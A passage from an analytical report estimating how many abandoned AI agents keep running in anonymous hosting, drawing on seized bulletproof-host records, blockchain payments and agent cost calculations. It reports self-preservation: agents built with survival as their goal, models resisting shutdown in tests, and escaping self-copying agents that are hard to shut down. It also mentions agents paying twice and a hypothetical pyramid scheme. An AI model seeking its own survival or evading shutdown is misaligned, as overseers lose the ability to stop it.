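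None of this is evidence that feral agents are common, and Hu and Fangting give no count. They describe a real forerunner, Spore.fun, which launched in 2024. Its agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to pay for their computing and create successors. A study of Spore.fun recorded both extinctions and survivals. The feral agents in Hu and Fangting's account start on the blockchain because an owner who wanted income put them there. Hu and Fangting don't argue that an agent abandoned on an ordinary server would move to a blockchain.

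An agent that went looking for this kind of hosting might easily pass for an ordinary customer. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) point out that an honest seller of computing may not know that the buyer is an agent. They are concerned with agents that make mistakes, are controlled by criminals, or pursue goals nobody intended. In their running example, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme that outsiders would struggle to trace back to it. They also argue that an agent may seek money without being told to, because money helps with nearly every goal.

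Xu, who wants agents to buy their own computing, disagrees on this last point. Xu writes that machines have no drive of their own to survive, and that somebody else has to specify their goals. If Xu is right, an abandoned agent that watches prices would not look for a new host when its server was about to stop. A capable one might if Marino and Juels are right, because it can't watch prices while it is switched off. Xu still wants agents to be supervised, and proposes emergency kill switches and a human sponsor who is fully liable for an agent at first, with insurance and deposits taking over later.

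### The self-clearing view

One view is that abandoned agents would not build up on anonymous hosting, because it is prepaid. Once the operator has gone, nobody adds money, and the server stops when the balance runs out.

It would not be empty of them. If operators abandon agents at a steady rate, the number running at any moment settles at:

agents running = agents abandoned per month × average months each one runs afterwards

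If 100 agents a month lost their operators and ran for three more months on average, the number running would level off at about 300. For it to keep growing, either operators would have to abandon agents at an ever faster rate, or some agents would have to run indefinitely.

The closest thing to a published defence is *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the two technologies, though it examines the narrower claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive" by itself. The survey distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules, and modern agents have a good deal of it. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, have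 it, but AI agents don't necessarily, because administrators can shut down the servers they run on. A wallet adds neither kind of autonomy. It adds automation, meaning that the agent can pay without a person approving each transaction, which ordinary financial systems also allow.

Allen and colleagues thus show that somebody can stop an agent that has money. The self-clearing view is that an agent without money stops even if nobody intervenes, which depends on the host's billing. Allen and colleagues also mention that operators can shut agents down, but a dead operator can't. The host still can, and normally does when payment stops or a complaint arrives. Sealed hardware doesn't prevent this, because whoever runs the machine can interrupt a sealed program and even return it to an earlier state, as Allen and colleagues note.

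The assumption that nobody adds money is doubtful, because the agent might earn some. Even if it earns less than it spends, its money will last longer. A $500 balance lasts 20 months at $25 a month. If the agent earns $15 a month, the balance falls by $10 a month and lasts 50 months. If it earns $25, the balance never runs out. Qu and colleagues add that an agent could manage on one narrow line of work, or on occasional earnings, if it keeps a reserve.

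Other people might pay too, such as a colleague who tops up a service that still looks useful, or an agent's admirers. Hu, Liu and Rong describe Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and wallet, which asked for and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Truth Terminal had a living creator, the artist Andy Ayrey, so it wasn't abandoned. But a gift of that size would cover a bill of $25 a month for more than 160 years, if the money kept its value and the host stayed in business.

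Hu and Fangting's claim that anyone can revive a bankrupt agent applies to what the agent keeps on a blockchain, such as its wallet and its contracts. If the agent runs on a rented virtual server, the host eventually deletes its disk when payments stop. After that, a late payment can't revive the agent unless a copy of its program exists somewhere else. Clearing is therefore usually permanent for agents on rented servers, which makes the self-clearing view stronger for them than *Agent Inheritance Protocol* would suggest.

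Outsiders can also cut off an agent's money. Allen and colleagues report that Circle and Tether, which issue dollar stablecoins, freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask. Marino and Juels accept that such controls, and identity checks where people exchange crypto for ordinary money, reduce their worries. But somebody has to single out the agent first, and one that pays $5 a month and bothers nobody is unlikely to attract attention.

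Allen and colleagues also give a warning that supports the gathering view. They describe "unstoppable autonomous agents", which are either built to persist or escape and copy themselves. They consider it an open research question how anyone could detect and shut down such agents on decentralized infrastructure, where no single party has the authority or the ability. The warning is compatible with their point about wallets. A wallet doesn't protect an agent if somebody can turn off its only server, but copies on many people's machines might, and an empty balance on one machine would then matter little. However, the warning concerns released and escaped agents, and a forgotten agent on a single prepaid server has no other copies.

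### The stay-put view

Both of the other views concern what happens to abandoned agents in anonymous hosting. It may be that few of them are there:

1. Most agents start on ordinary hosting, on company accounts or on people's own devices.
2. Operators rarely plan to abandon an agent, so the prospect doesn't affect where they put it.
3. An abandoned agent seldom moves.
4. Automatic billing can keep an ordinary server running long after its operator has gone.

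On this view, most abandoned agents are on ordinary hosting, where the host could already learn little from payment records about whether the operator was still there. No source discussed so far defends this view in full, but several contain parts of it.

Hu, Liu and Rong wrote in 2025 that most agents built on language models still run on a central cloud host, that their owners pay for every model call, and that either the owner or the model company can halt them at any moment. They gave no figures for this, which was background to a study of the exceptions. They expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to move agents towards private clouds and local devices. That would take agents away from the big hosts, but not to anonymous ones. The DN42 agent also fits the view that abandoned agents will stay where they are, since it ran up its bill on AWS, charged to a card.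 But it is a single case, and its operator was alive.

The second premise is plausible, but it has exceptions. Someone who values privacy may rent anonymous hosting for an ordinary agent and then forget about it. Someone who sets up an agent to run for years, as in Zittrain's example of the prepaid bot, may pay in cryptocurrency because they don't intend to come back. Both put their agents in anonymous hosting before abandoning them, so the stay-put view depends on such people being rare.

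To move, an agent must buy a new server, copy its program, memory and keys to it, and start itself there. An agent that sorts a company's mail has no instruction to do this and perhaps no permission to spend money. Allen and colleagues also report that in tests, models complete many of the individual steps but not the whole sequence, and that identity checks are a particular obstacle. In the long run, this result counts against the stay-put view, because if identity checks are what stops an agent from moving, a more capable agent would go to hosts without them.

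The fourth premise is the weakest. An updated card can be charged for years, but a dead customer's card usually fails much sooner, and payments to the model provider can also lapse. If those payments stop first, the server may keep running without a working agent, so a count of forgotten servers would overstate the number of abandoned agents.

Some agents run where no host receives any payment for them. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, left thousands of systems with a copy of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, that had full access to the machine and was installed without consent. An attacker had put those copies there for a purpose, so they were not abandoned. If the attacker lost interest, any copies still working would be abandoned agents on computers whose owners unknowingly paid for the electricity. Card records and wallet addresses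 would not lead to them, because nobody had rented anything.

### What divides the views

If operators abandon agents at a steady rate, the number in anonymous hosting should keep rising on the gathering view and level off on the self-clearing view. The stay-put view is compatible with either trend, as long as the number is small compared with the number on ordinary hosting. A single count could not show which trend holds, since 300 agents might be a plateau or an early point in continued growth. Qu and colleagues object that rare agents can still matter, as early malware did, and that control by cloud companies and governments affects how common such agents are but can't prevent them from existing. Hu and Fangting say that one immortal agent without an owner would be enough to make the category real. Both points may be right, but one such agent would not show that abandoned agents gather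 in anonymous hosting.

A few long-running agents can make up a large share of the abandoned agents running at any moment. Suppose that operators abandon 100 agents a year in anonymous hosting, and that 99 stop after three months while one runs for ten years. After ten years, about 25 short-lived agents and ten long-lived ones are running at any moment. Long-lived agents are then 1 per cent of those abandoned but nearly 30 per cent of those still running. Researchers who followed newly abandoned agents would conclude that they don't build up, while researchers who examined the agents running on a given day would find many old ones. To choose between the views, researchers need to know how many agents last for years, which they can't learn from an average or typical running time.

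The gathering and stay-put views can both be right about location, because a place may hold far more than its share of abandoned agents and still hold a minority of them. In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 agents, or 5 per cent, are in anonymous hosting and the rest are on ordinary hosting. If 1 per cent of the agents on ordinary hosting are abandoned, and agents in anonymous hosting are five times as likely to be, there are 95 abandoned agents on ordinary hosting and 25 in anonymous hosting. Anonymous hosting then has about 21 per cent of the abandoned agents. To have the majority, its agents would have to be more than 19 times as likely to be abandoned as those on ordinary hosting. The smaller a segment's share of all agents, the larger this difference has to be.

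The remaining traces are hard to interpret because abandonment is easier to confirm on ordinary hosting. A host with a name on file can, at least in principle, learn that the customer has died and identify an unexplained server as running an abandoned agent. A host with only a wallet address can't check this, and a living operator who values privacy looks the same as a dead one. A survey of confirmed cases would therefore favour the stay-put view, and a survey of agents that nobody can trace to an owner would favour the gathering view, whichever was true. Blockchain records can also mislead. Marino and Juels point out that a smart contract can go on taking money from victims after the agent that created it has stopped, so activity on the ledger doesn't prove that an agent is still running.

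## How large the anonymous segment is

Nobody has counted the anonymous segment of the hosting market. Evidence about parts of it comes from host records that police seized, host traffic that researchers observed, and payments recorded on public blockchains. These sources cover a handful of companies and networks, and several of the companies served criminals. They support an estimate with a very wide range.

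### Why there is no census

A researcher counting hosts from outside first has to decide what a host is. The internet consists of separately run networks, called autonomous systems, each of which announces to the others which addresses it handles. In 2016 Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues published *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers*, a study for the Dutch police, who wanted to know which hosts in the Netherlands were the worst for crime. It starts by treating every network that routed Dutch addresses as a host, then lists the problems with this method. Some of the networks belong to banks, universities or home internet providers. A hosting company may run several networks, while a reseller usually has none, so its customers appear under the company it rents from. Registers of who owns which addresses are more detailed but messy. The Dutch host Leaseweb, for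 example, may appear in them under several names.

Size is also hard to measure. Most researchers count the addresses a network announces, because anyone can look them up, but many of those addresses host nothing or are leased to somebody else. Noroozian and colleagues also counted the domains each network hosts and the addresses those domains point to. A host that puts hundreds of small sites on one address looks tiny when measured by addresses and large when measured by domains. They also considered customer numbers but had too little data to use them. Both domain measures are even worse for AI agents, since an agent that reads mail and sends requests to a model doesn't need a domain name.

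Lists of known bad servers do not fill the gap. Noroozian and colleagues collected eight such lists for 2014 and found that 93 per cent of the entries, each a domain paired with an address, appeared on only one list. Some disagreement is natural because the lists cover different kinds of abuse, but so little overlap suggests that each includes only a small share of bad servers.

Hosts also move addresses between networks. Silent Push, a security company, reported that ranges of Aeza Group's IP addresses began moving to a network run by Hypercore on 20 July 2025, less than three weeks after the United States sanctioned Aeza. A census by network would have recorded one host shrinking and another growing, even though the customers on those addresses may not have changed.

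### MaxiDed's seized records

The best evidence comes from the database of MaxiDed, a bulletproof host registered in Dominica. Dutch and Thai police took it down in May 2018 and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. Dutch investigators restored the database from the seized servers and let researchers study it. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analyses the records, which run from January 2011 to the takedown. The researchers had good reason to think the records were genuine, because police had spent over two years tapping the server that held them, and the intercepted data matched the database.

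Like many bulletproof hosts, MaxiDed had no network or addresses of its own. It had become a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers belonging to ordinary hosting companies. The merchants often copied offers from those companies' auction pages, added a mark-up, and ticked boxes to show which kinds of abuse they would tolerate. After a customer paid, the merchant rented the server from its owner. MaxiDed kept 20 per cent of each sale, and customers never learned that the merchants existed. The servers came from 394 companies, 15 of which hosted half of the servers sold for abuse.

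MaxiDed's database held 308,396 registered users, but only 6,782 of them ever bought a server. Three bursts of apparently artificial sign-ups inflated the number of registrations, which was about 45 times the number of customers. At its peak, MaxiDed had 1,620 servers running at once.

The business took in $3.4 million over the whole period, or about $500 per paying customer. Its best year was 2016, when it took in $733,151. Its total profit was about $280,000 before staff and office costs, which the researchers had no record of. Prices were closer to ordinary ones than earlier writers had assumed. The median virtual server cost $25 a month from merchants who prohibited abuse and $35 from those who allowed it. The median dedicated physical server cost $95 and $146, respectively.

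MaxiDed offered 23 payment methods over the years, and customers used 20 of them. WebMoney, an online payment service, brought in $1.49 million (44 per cent of revenue), and Bitcoin brought in $1.32 million (39 per cent). PayPal became much harder for MaxiDed to use during 2015, and the company dropped it entirely in early 2018, after adding eight more cryptocurrencies. So for most of its life, a good part of MaxiDed's income passed through companies that kept their own records. The Dutch police obtained by subpoena ten days of transactions on one WebMoney wallet, and the researchers could match 17 of the 31 payments that MaxiDed had logged there. MaxiDed itself seems to have known only what customers chose to tell it, since they typed in their own country and some left it blank.

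The records also show how much an outsider would have missed. The researchers checked the public ownership records for ten MaxiDed servers at each of 22 reputable upstream companies. In 24 per cent of cases these showed that the company had passed the address on to somebody else, and none named MaxiDed. Domain records pointed to at most 985 of MaxiDed's addresses in any year from 2016 to 2018, well short of the 1,620 servers that ran at its peak. Blocklists did worse, and the one that flagged the most addresses in 2017 caught 40 out of 906. A census based on public sources would have counted MaxiDed's servers under 394 other companies.

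MaxiDed's customers paid in advance, usually for short terms. The median term ranged from 31 days for servers that allowed the riskiest abuse to about three months for the least risky. Of roughly 14,250 servers, 45 per cent stopped when the first term ended, and 19 per cent stopped earlier because the upstream company had shut them down after complaints. The other 36 per cent ran past the first term, so somebody had paid again. A customer who disappeared would therefore usually have left a server with weeks remaining on its term.

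These records cover one company and end in 2018, before anyone was renting servers for AI agents. To protect customers' privacy, the researchers did not read their messages with staff, so they could not tell why people stopped paying. They could see what MaxiDed paid its merchants, but not what the merchants paid their own suppliers or sold elsewhere. The revenue also understates the number of servers in use, because MaxiDed's owners ran a file-sharing site on servers rented through their own marketplace and left about $400,000 of the site's bills unpaid.

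MaxiDed was also larger than its known competitors. Shortly before the takedown it advertised 2,921 packages that allowed abuse, while five similar hosts in an earlier study advertised 94 in total. Advertised packages are a poor measure of business, because customers had bought only about a fifth of those that MaxiDed ever offered for abuse. Noroozian and colleagues concluded from this surplus that the market had plenty of servers but too few customers. If they are right, there were probably not hundreds of other hosts of MaxiDed's size.

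### CyberBunker seen from outside

By contrast, researchers studying CyberBunker had no customer records and worked from internet traffic. CyberBunker was also an older kind of bulletproof host, with its own IP addresses and its own machines in a former NATO bunker in Germany. About 600 police officers raided it in September 2019.

For *CyberBunker 2.0*, Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld looked up which addresses the domains of three drug shops named in the prosecutors' indictment had pointed to, which led them to one address range. A blocklist entry for the same network led them to two more, for a total of 2,304 addresses. They then searched weekly lookups of about 200 million domain names, made between 2016 and 2019, and found 1,159 domains that pointed to 207 addresses in these ranges. Two usual measures of a host's size, the number of addresses it holds and the number that domains point to,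 therefore differ elevenfold for CyberBunker, and neither counts its customers.

The number of customers is also hard to estimate from the domains. Eighteen addresses held nearly 70 per cent of them, and a single address held 372. The researchers could recover old copies of the pages for 468 domains. Nearly three-quarters of those were blogs of automatically generated text, parked domains, or pages that fitted no category, while 37 were online shops and 33 sold drugs. One person can register hundreds of junk blogs in an afternoon, so the 372 domains at one address might have belonged to anywhere from one customer to 372.

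The researchers also had samples of traffic for six weeks in the summer of 2019 from a very large internet provider and an exchange point where networks swap traffic. The total was 18.9 terabytes, an average of about 42 megabits a second, which is less than many household connections can carry. (The study gives an average of 4.5 megabits, which does not follow from its total.) Almost none of the 100 networks that exchanged the most traffic with CyberBunker at one place were also in the top 100 at the other, and a third vantage point might have shown yet another set.

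The traffic they saw was mostly automated. Servers in the bunker were scanning more than 88,000 blocks of addresses for routers with a weakness in their remote login. An unusually large number of web packets of 200 to 300 bytes also went to around 400 blocks of addresses, and these looked like instructions to infected computers. The samples contained no message contents, and the researchers couldn't link them to individual users.

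An AI agent in the bunker would have been hard to spot in data like these. It would have had no domain to count, and its requests to a model provider would have looked like any other encrypted web traffic. The study also doesn't cover payments, servers that sent little traffic, or traffic that took another route. It tested one method for finding hosts like CyberBunker automatically, which looks for networks that keep changing upstream suppliers as those suppliers drop them. CyberBunker kept the same suppliers from 2013 until the raid, so this method would have missed it.

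### Payments to Aeza

A public ledger can show how much an address has received without anyone seizing anything, but that amount isn't necessarily the host's income. When the US Treasury sanctioned the hosting company Aeza on 1 July 2025, it listed one address on the Tron blockchain. Chainalysis's *OFAC Sanctions Aeza Group for Hosting Global Bulletproof Service which Enabled Cybercriminals* (2025) reports that the address had received more than $350,000, and TRM Labs' *US Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Aeza Group* (2025) gives the same figure. Both companies sell blockchain tracing and were reading the same ledger, so their agreement confirms the total the address received but not that it was Aeza's income.

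The $350,000 received at Aeza's listed address is almost certainly only part of its revenue. According to Chainalysis, Aeza's customers paid through a payment processor, which made their deposits hard to trace. The listed address seems to have been an administrative wallet that collected money from the processor and forwarded it to exchanges, and customers only occasionally paid into it directly. The figure leaves out any other wallets and any payments in ordinary money. It is about half of what MaxiDed took in during its best year, but it is a minimum and covers an unstated period.

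The number of customers can't be worked out from the total either. Chainalysis identified one likely customer, a seller of software that steals passwords, whose regular payments matched the prices of some of Aeza's services. Such a match requires a known criminal wallet, a price list and a pattern of payments. If a person paid $5 a month from a new wallet, an analyst would have none of these except perhaps the price list.

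Nominis (2025), another tracing company, wrote that the wallet stayed in use after the sanctions, but it published this on 2 July, only a day after the announcement. It also wrote that the wallet "held" $350,000, whereas the other two companies said the wallet had received that much. Most of that money had presumably moved on.

### What users pay on decentralized markets

Decentralized compute markets publish far more data, because each lease leaves a record on a blockchain, but it is hard to tell which of their many numbers measures use. A market can advertise every machine connected to it, rented or not. Many of these networks also pay owners in newly issued coins for keeping machines available, so an owner can earn money without any customers. Only the machines that customers pay for count toward the size of the anonymous segment.

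Akash has few active leases. It averaged 583 in the first quarter of 2026, down from 610 in the previous quarter, according to figures from the research firm Messari published by TokenPost. Customers spent $253,250 on leases that quarter, down 45 per cent. Over the same three months, Akash's own coin rose from roughly $0.35 to $0.50, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, which connects much of the rise to a change in how the network issues and destroys coins. The coin's price is therefore not a guide to how much computing people rent.

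Customers opened 43,540 new leases in that quarter, a 27 per cent increase. Dividing the number running by the number started each day gives an average running time:

583 active leases ÷ 484 new leases a day ≈ 1.2 days

Most leases were probably tests or short jobs that lasted minutes or hours, with a smaller number running for weeks. Still, 583 is the number to use for how much was running at once, and 43,540 would overstate it by a factor of about 75.

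Akash Network's review of 2025 is a vendor's account of its own business, and it overstates the growth shown in its table. It says that growth "accelerated dramatically across every metric". Customers did create 3.1 million deployments, more than five times as many as in 2024, and spend $3.15 million, more than twice as much. But new leases rose by only 2 per cent, and the number of active deployments at the end of the year fell by 69 per cent, from 4,294 to 1,330. About three-quarters of the spending was in Akash's coin, so the dollar total also depends on the coin's price at the time.

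The yearly totals are consistent with Akash's cumulative total. Javed (2026) wrote in Akash's *Q1 2026 Report* that customers' spending since the network began had passed $5 million during the quarter. Akash's figures for 2024 and 2025 plus Messari's for the first quarter come to $4.8 million, which leaves a plausible $200,000 or so for the earlier years. Customers spent well over half of the cumulative total in a single year.

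Other counts of the same market are much less believable. An unsigned article, *Akash Network pitches the Homenode thesis*, puts the number of active leases at roughly 18,000 on any given day, thirty times Messari's average. At that count, customers would have paid an average of less than $5 a month per lease on a network that promotes itself for its AI chips. Messari's figure fits customer spending better.

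The same article repeats a claim by io.net, a rival market, to have over 300,000 verified graphics chips, the processors that AI models run on, and adds that outsiders can't tell how many are in use. For Akash, Index.vn's *Akash AI model fuels AKT's 17% rally* gives 61 active providers, about 11,000 ordinary processors and 217 available graphics chips around May 2026. The news site took these figures from someone else's dashboard, and it is unclear whether "available" means idle or merely connected. If the figures are right, Akash had room for roughly 11,000 agents at most, assuming each agent took one ordinary processor and nobody else used the network.

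The number of leases on these markets doesn't equal the number of customers, just as the number of domains doesn't elsewhere. Javed reports that AkashML, a service that sells access to AI models running on the network, was handling 1.7 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. The people and programs using it don't rent machines on Akash themselves, and thousands of them could share one lease. Lease counts also include some customers who paid by card through the Console and so aren't part of the anonymous segment.

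### Privacy-focused hosts

Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of lawful hosts that rent ordinary virtual servers for cryptocurrency, and neither the hosts nor their payment processors appear to disclose how many customers pay this way. This is unsurprising, since the hosts tend to be small private companies that sell discretion and have no duty to report to investors.

The large tracing companies do not count them either, because their totals concern crime. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* estimates that criminals and sanctioned parties received $158 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. It calls this figure a "floor" because analysts often link a wallet to a criminal only years later. The total covers transfers on five blockchains to addresses that TRM has tied to crime or sanctions, so it would exclude law-abiding hosts and payments in Monero, which runs on its own blockchain.

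This gap matters most because someone who rents a small server anonymously to run an agent, with no criminal purpose, would probably use one of these hosts.

### An estimate with its assumptions

MaxiDed is the one host whose size is known from internal data, so an estimate can start there. It had 1,620 servers at its peak and took in about $733,000 in its best year. That works out to about $38 a month per server, close to its median price for a virtual server, so the two figures are reasonably consistent.

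All bulletproof hosts together are ten times the size of MaxiDed in the low case and a hundred times in the high case. The low figure is based on how far MaxiDed outranked the competitors in the comparison, and the high one allows for growth since 2018 and undiscovered hosts. In the low case, privacy-focused hosts and crypto-paid resellers have as many servers as the bulletproof hosts, at $5 a month each. In the high case, they have ten times as many, at $25 a month, MaxiDed's median price for a virtual server that allowed no abuse. The decentralized markets consist of Akash alone in the low case, at its early 2026 level. In the high case, they are ten times Akash's 2025 figures, to account for io.net, Golem, Flux and the rest.

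| Part of the segment | Low: servers | Low: revenue a year | High: servers | High: revenue a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproof hosts | 16,200 | $7.3 million | 162,000 | $73 million |
| Privacy-focused hosts and crypto-paid resellers | 16,200 | $1.0 million | 1,620,000 | $486 million |
| Decentralized compute markets | 583 | $1.0 million | 13,300 | $32 million |
| Total | about 33,000 | about $9 million | about 1.8 million | about $590 million |

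The high case has more than fifty times as many servers as the low one. Nine-tenths of the servers in the high case come from the second row, which is based only on a guess that lawful customers who want privacy outnumber criminal ones by at most ten to one. Reliable figures from a few privacy-focused hosts, or from a company that processes their payments, would narrow the estimate more than data from another seized bulletproof host.

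The table covers only the kinds of hosting that let a customer pay without giving a bank-verified name, so it misses some servers that fit the definition. People also rent from ordinary hosts under false names or with stolen cards, as the administrator of First VPN did with invented identities, and outsiders cannot tell those accounts from honest ones. Many ordinary hosts never verify their customers' names, so a strict reading of the definition would include much of the budget hosting market. The table also leaves out computing that programs buy request by request from their own wallets, because the published transaction counts do not separate computing from other purchases.

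Even the high estimate for the anonymous segment is small compared with the ordinary cloud market. AWS sells more than $100 billion of cloud services a year, and industry analysts usually put its share at around 30 per cent, which implies a total market of about $350 billion or more. The anonymous segment would then account for between 0.003 and 0.17 per cent of customer spending. If the true figure were five times the high estimate, the share would still be under 1 per cent.

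### The part that could matter for agents

Revenue is a misleading measure here, however, because most agents need only a small server. Much of the ordinary cloud market's revenue comes from large companies that run databases, store data and train models, and one of them can spend as much as a million people with $5 servers. The anonymous segment's share of small servers must therefore be larger than its share of revenue, but nobody has published figures showing how much larger.

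Most of Akash's revenue also comes from something other than small agents. Spending that quarter averaged about $145 a month per active lease, 29 times the price of a $5 server. A few expensive leases for graphics chips could account for most of that spending, and many of the other leases could be cheap. But at most 583 leases of all kinds were running on an average day, so even if half of them were agents, there would be fewer than 300.

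Bulletproof hosts rent out many whole machines, which an agent seldom needs. About 36 per cent of the packages MaxiDed was advertising for abuse before its takedown were virtual servers. If we apply that share to the first row of the table and keep all of the second row, about 22,000 to 1.7 million small servers remain on which an anonymous agent might run. Nobody knows what fraction of them run one. If one in a hundred did, there would be 220 to 17,000 agents in these two kinds of hosting, and only some of those would have lost their operators. One server can run several agents, so the number could be higher.

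These figures bear on the stay-put view. If anonymous hosting had 5 per cent of all agents, it could hold most of the abandoned ones only if its agents were more than 19 times as likely to be abandoned as others. If its share of agents were as small as its share of revenue in the high case, they would have to be nearly 600 times as likely. Its share of agents could be larger than that because agents need so little computing, and at 2 per cent the figure would be 49 times.

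## How long an agent keeps running after its operator leaves

The size of the anonymous segment limits how many abandoned agents it could hold. The number running there on a given day also depends on how long each one lasts, which on prepaid hosting depends mostly on how much money is available to pay for it.

### Runway for three agents

The time an agent can keep going on the money it has is:

runway in days = balance ÷ (daily spending − daily income)

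If income matches or exceeds spending, the money never runs out and something else has to stop the agent. The relevant balance is the one remaining when the operator leaves, which is usually less than the last payment. An operator who buys 90 days at a time, refills only when the balance is nearly gone and leaves at a random moment will have 45 days remaining on average.

Spending depends mainly on how often the agent calls its model. Many agents work on what Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, calls a heartbeat. The program wakes at set intervals, looks for work, does it and goes idle again, using inference each time it wakes. An agent that wakes once an hour, sends its model 20,000 tokens of instructions and news, and gets 1,000 tokens back would send 480,000 tokens and receive 24,000 in a day.

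DeepSeek V4 Pro is an example of a cheap model. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) lists its peak prices as $1.32 per million tokens sent and $3.96 per million received, taken from DeepSeek's documentation on 23 September 2026. At these prices, the hourly agent would spend 73 cents a day on inference. A $5-a-month server would add 16 cents, for a total of 89 cents a day.

The calculation uses assumed prices for the other two agents. One runs on the same server but calls a leading model at ten times the price per token. The other runs an open-weight model on a graphics chip rented for $2 an hour. It pays no per-token fee, but it pays for the chip even when it has no work to do.

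| Agent | Cost a day, waking hourly | $500 lasts | Cost a day, waking every ten minutes | $500 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 server, cheap model | $0.89 | 560 days | $4.54 | 110 days |
| $5 server, leading model | $7.45 | 67 days | $43.88 | 11 days |
| Rented graphics chip, open-weight model | $48.00 | 10 days | $48.00 | 10 days |

The same $500 can therefore last a year and a half or less than two weeks. The cost estimate for the cheap agent is probably a little high, because it uses peak prices and leaves out the discounts vendors often give for repeated text. At these prices, renting a chip becomes cheaper than using DeepSeek only if the agent wakes more than about 1,600 times a day, or roughly every 55 seconds. An operator who rents a chip for an agent that wakes less often must have another reason, such as not wanting an account with a model vendor.

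Many operators keep separate balances with the host and the model seller, and these can run out at different times. If the operator of the cheap agent had put $250 in each, the model credit would last 343 days and the server credit more than four years. The agent would stop working when the model credit ran out, but the host would keep the server running for over three more years with nothing on it making decisions.

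An unattended agent may also waste money. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that buy data with their own wallets. When a seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought, they did so in 52 of 108 encounters. The test doesn't show how often real sellers try this. An operator who reads the payment record can stop the repeat payments, but an abandoned agent has no one checking its record.

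To run indefinitely, the three hourly agents would have to earn 89 cents, $7.45 and $48 a day. The first amount looks very small, and much of the gathering view depends on whether agents can earn it.

### The Conway automaton

In February 2026 a developer named Sigil Wen released the automaton, an open-source agent designed to pay its own costs. It comes from Conway, the project mentioned in Qureshi's essay. Each automaton has a wallet of stablecoins, and its heartbeat checks the balance as well as the list of tasks. The balance determines which of several survival tiers the agent is in. The agent runs normally when it has enough money and conserves resources when it has little. Christopher writes that the loop stops when the balance reaches zero.

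An agent with no income can run much longer if it switches to a cheaper model when its balance gets low. For example, an agent with $500 that used the leading model until it had $100 left and then switched to the cheap one would spend the first $400 in 54 days and the last $100 in another 112. It would run for 166 days instead of 67. Dividing such an agent's balance by its spending before the switch will therefore underestimate how long it can run.

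Xu disagrees with Marino and Juels about whether an agent would look for money unprompted. An automaton would keep trying to earn money even if its owner lost interest, because its designer made survival its goal. Christopher finds that goal worrying, since models have already gone to some lengths in tests to avoid being switched off. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to developing such agents at all, arguing that they lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI.

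The automaton depends on Conway Cloud, a marketplace where it buys its servers and inference. Conway Cloud takes stablecoins and requires no account or identification. If it closed, even an automaton with plenty of money would stop unless it found another seller willing to deal with it in time.

TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), which summarizes an interview from the week of the release, reports that Wen was loading server credits for the marketplace $1,000 at a time, that agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out personal credit cards trying to keep up. Conway had no announced funding and no corporate entity at the time. If this account is right, some of the first automatons were running on Wen's credit, and a declined card could have stopped many of them at once.

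Wen also said in the interview that thousands of automatons were running, based on how many were checking GitHub, which hosts the code, for new versions. Nobody outside the project appears to have confirmed the number. Even if it is right, an update check shows only that a copy of the program is running. One enthusiast can start a hundred copies, and a copy that has never earned anything checks as often as a profitable one. Wen was vague about which ways of earning worked, and he expected most automatons to fail and a few to do very well.

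An outsider could confirm much less. People could read and run the public code. The day after the interview, Christopher wrote that whether Conway Cloud delivered at any meaningful scale was "yet to be verified". The drained credits are better evidence that the agents spent money than that they earned it, since agents that paid for themselves would not have needed the credits.

### What agents have earned

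The most detailed account of an agent looking for paid work is *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, which samiopenlife writes as the agent itself. The agent had a budget of $30 a day, nearly all for inference, and in 79 days it earned $50, from one job in the second week building a bot for a client. Two publishing sites, one American and one Japanese, then shut its accounts without giving a reason, and a third limited how often it could post. It lost every job it bid for on a marketplace for agents, and a listing on another brought no work. All five routes had failed by about day 40.

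Nobody has checked the post's figures, and the total spent is just the daily budget multiplied by the number of days. The post ends by asking readers to buy a $5 collection of essays, and a touching story of failure could help sell it. Readers can't tell how much of the writing or job-hunting a person did. The account covers only one agent, and a better-designed one might have found more clients.

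Cost matters as much as income. At $30 a day, $50 bought less than two days, but it would have run the cheap agent in the table for eight weeks. A single payment like this should be counted in the balance. If it were averaged over the 79 days as daily income, the formula would give the cheap agent a runway of more than five years, based on one job that never recurred. An agent that does modest work on a cheap model could last much longer than one that spends heavily on reasoning about how to find customers.

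In *Meet Steve* (2026), the stablecoin company Circle gave eight agents a wallet each and told them to earn what they could by predicting the last three matches of the men's football World Cup. The agents paid per request for live match data through x402 and placed bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. One reduced its position partway through the England–Argentina match and kept most of its gain. Some decided they had no advantage and sat a match out. Those that bet aggressively mostly lost money. The agents could not raise their own spending limits, and all of them stayed within those limits.

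Circle, which sells the tools the agents used, called this a success but did not give their starting balance, so it is unclear whether they made a profit. Together they ended with a little over $10,000, which would be a gain of a quarter if each had started with $1,000 but a loss of more than a third if each had started with $2,000. Even if the starting balance were known, three matches would be too few to tell skill from luck. Betting also moves money between bettors without creating any, so it could support a few skilled agents but not a large population of average ones.

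The agents in Spore.fun raised money for their computing by issuing digital tokens and promoting them to the public on the social network X. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) follows the experiment from its launch in December 2024, using 17,214 posts by the original agent, the agents' transactions on the Solana blockchain, and interviews with two of the developers. An agent could create successors if its token reached a total value of $500,000. If it missed that target within a set time, such as 14 days, it had to shut down and transfer its remaining money to a common treasury.

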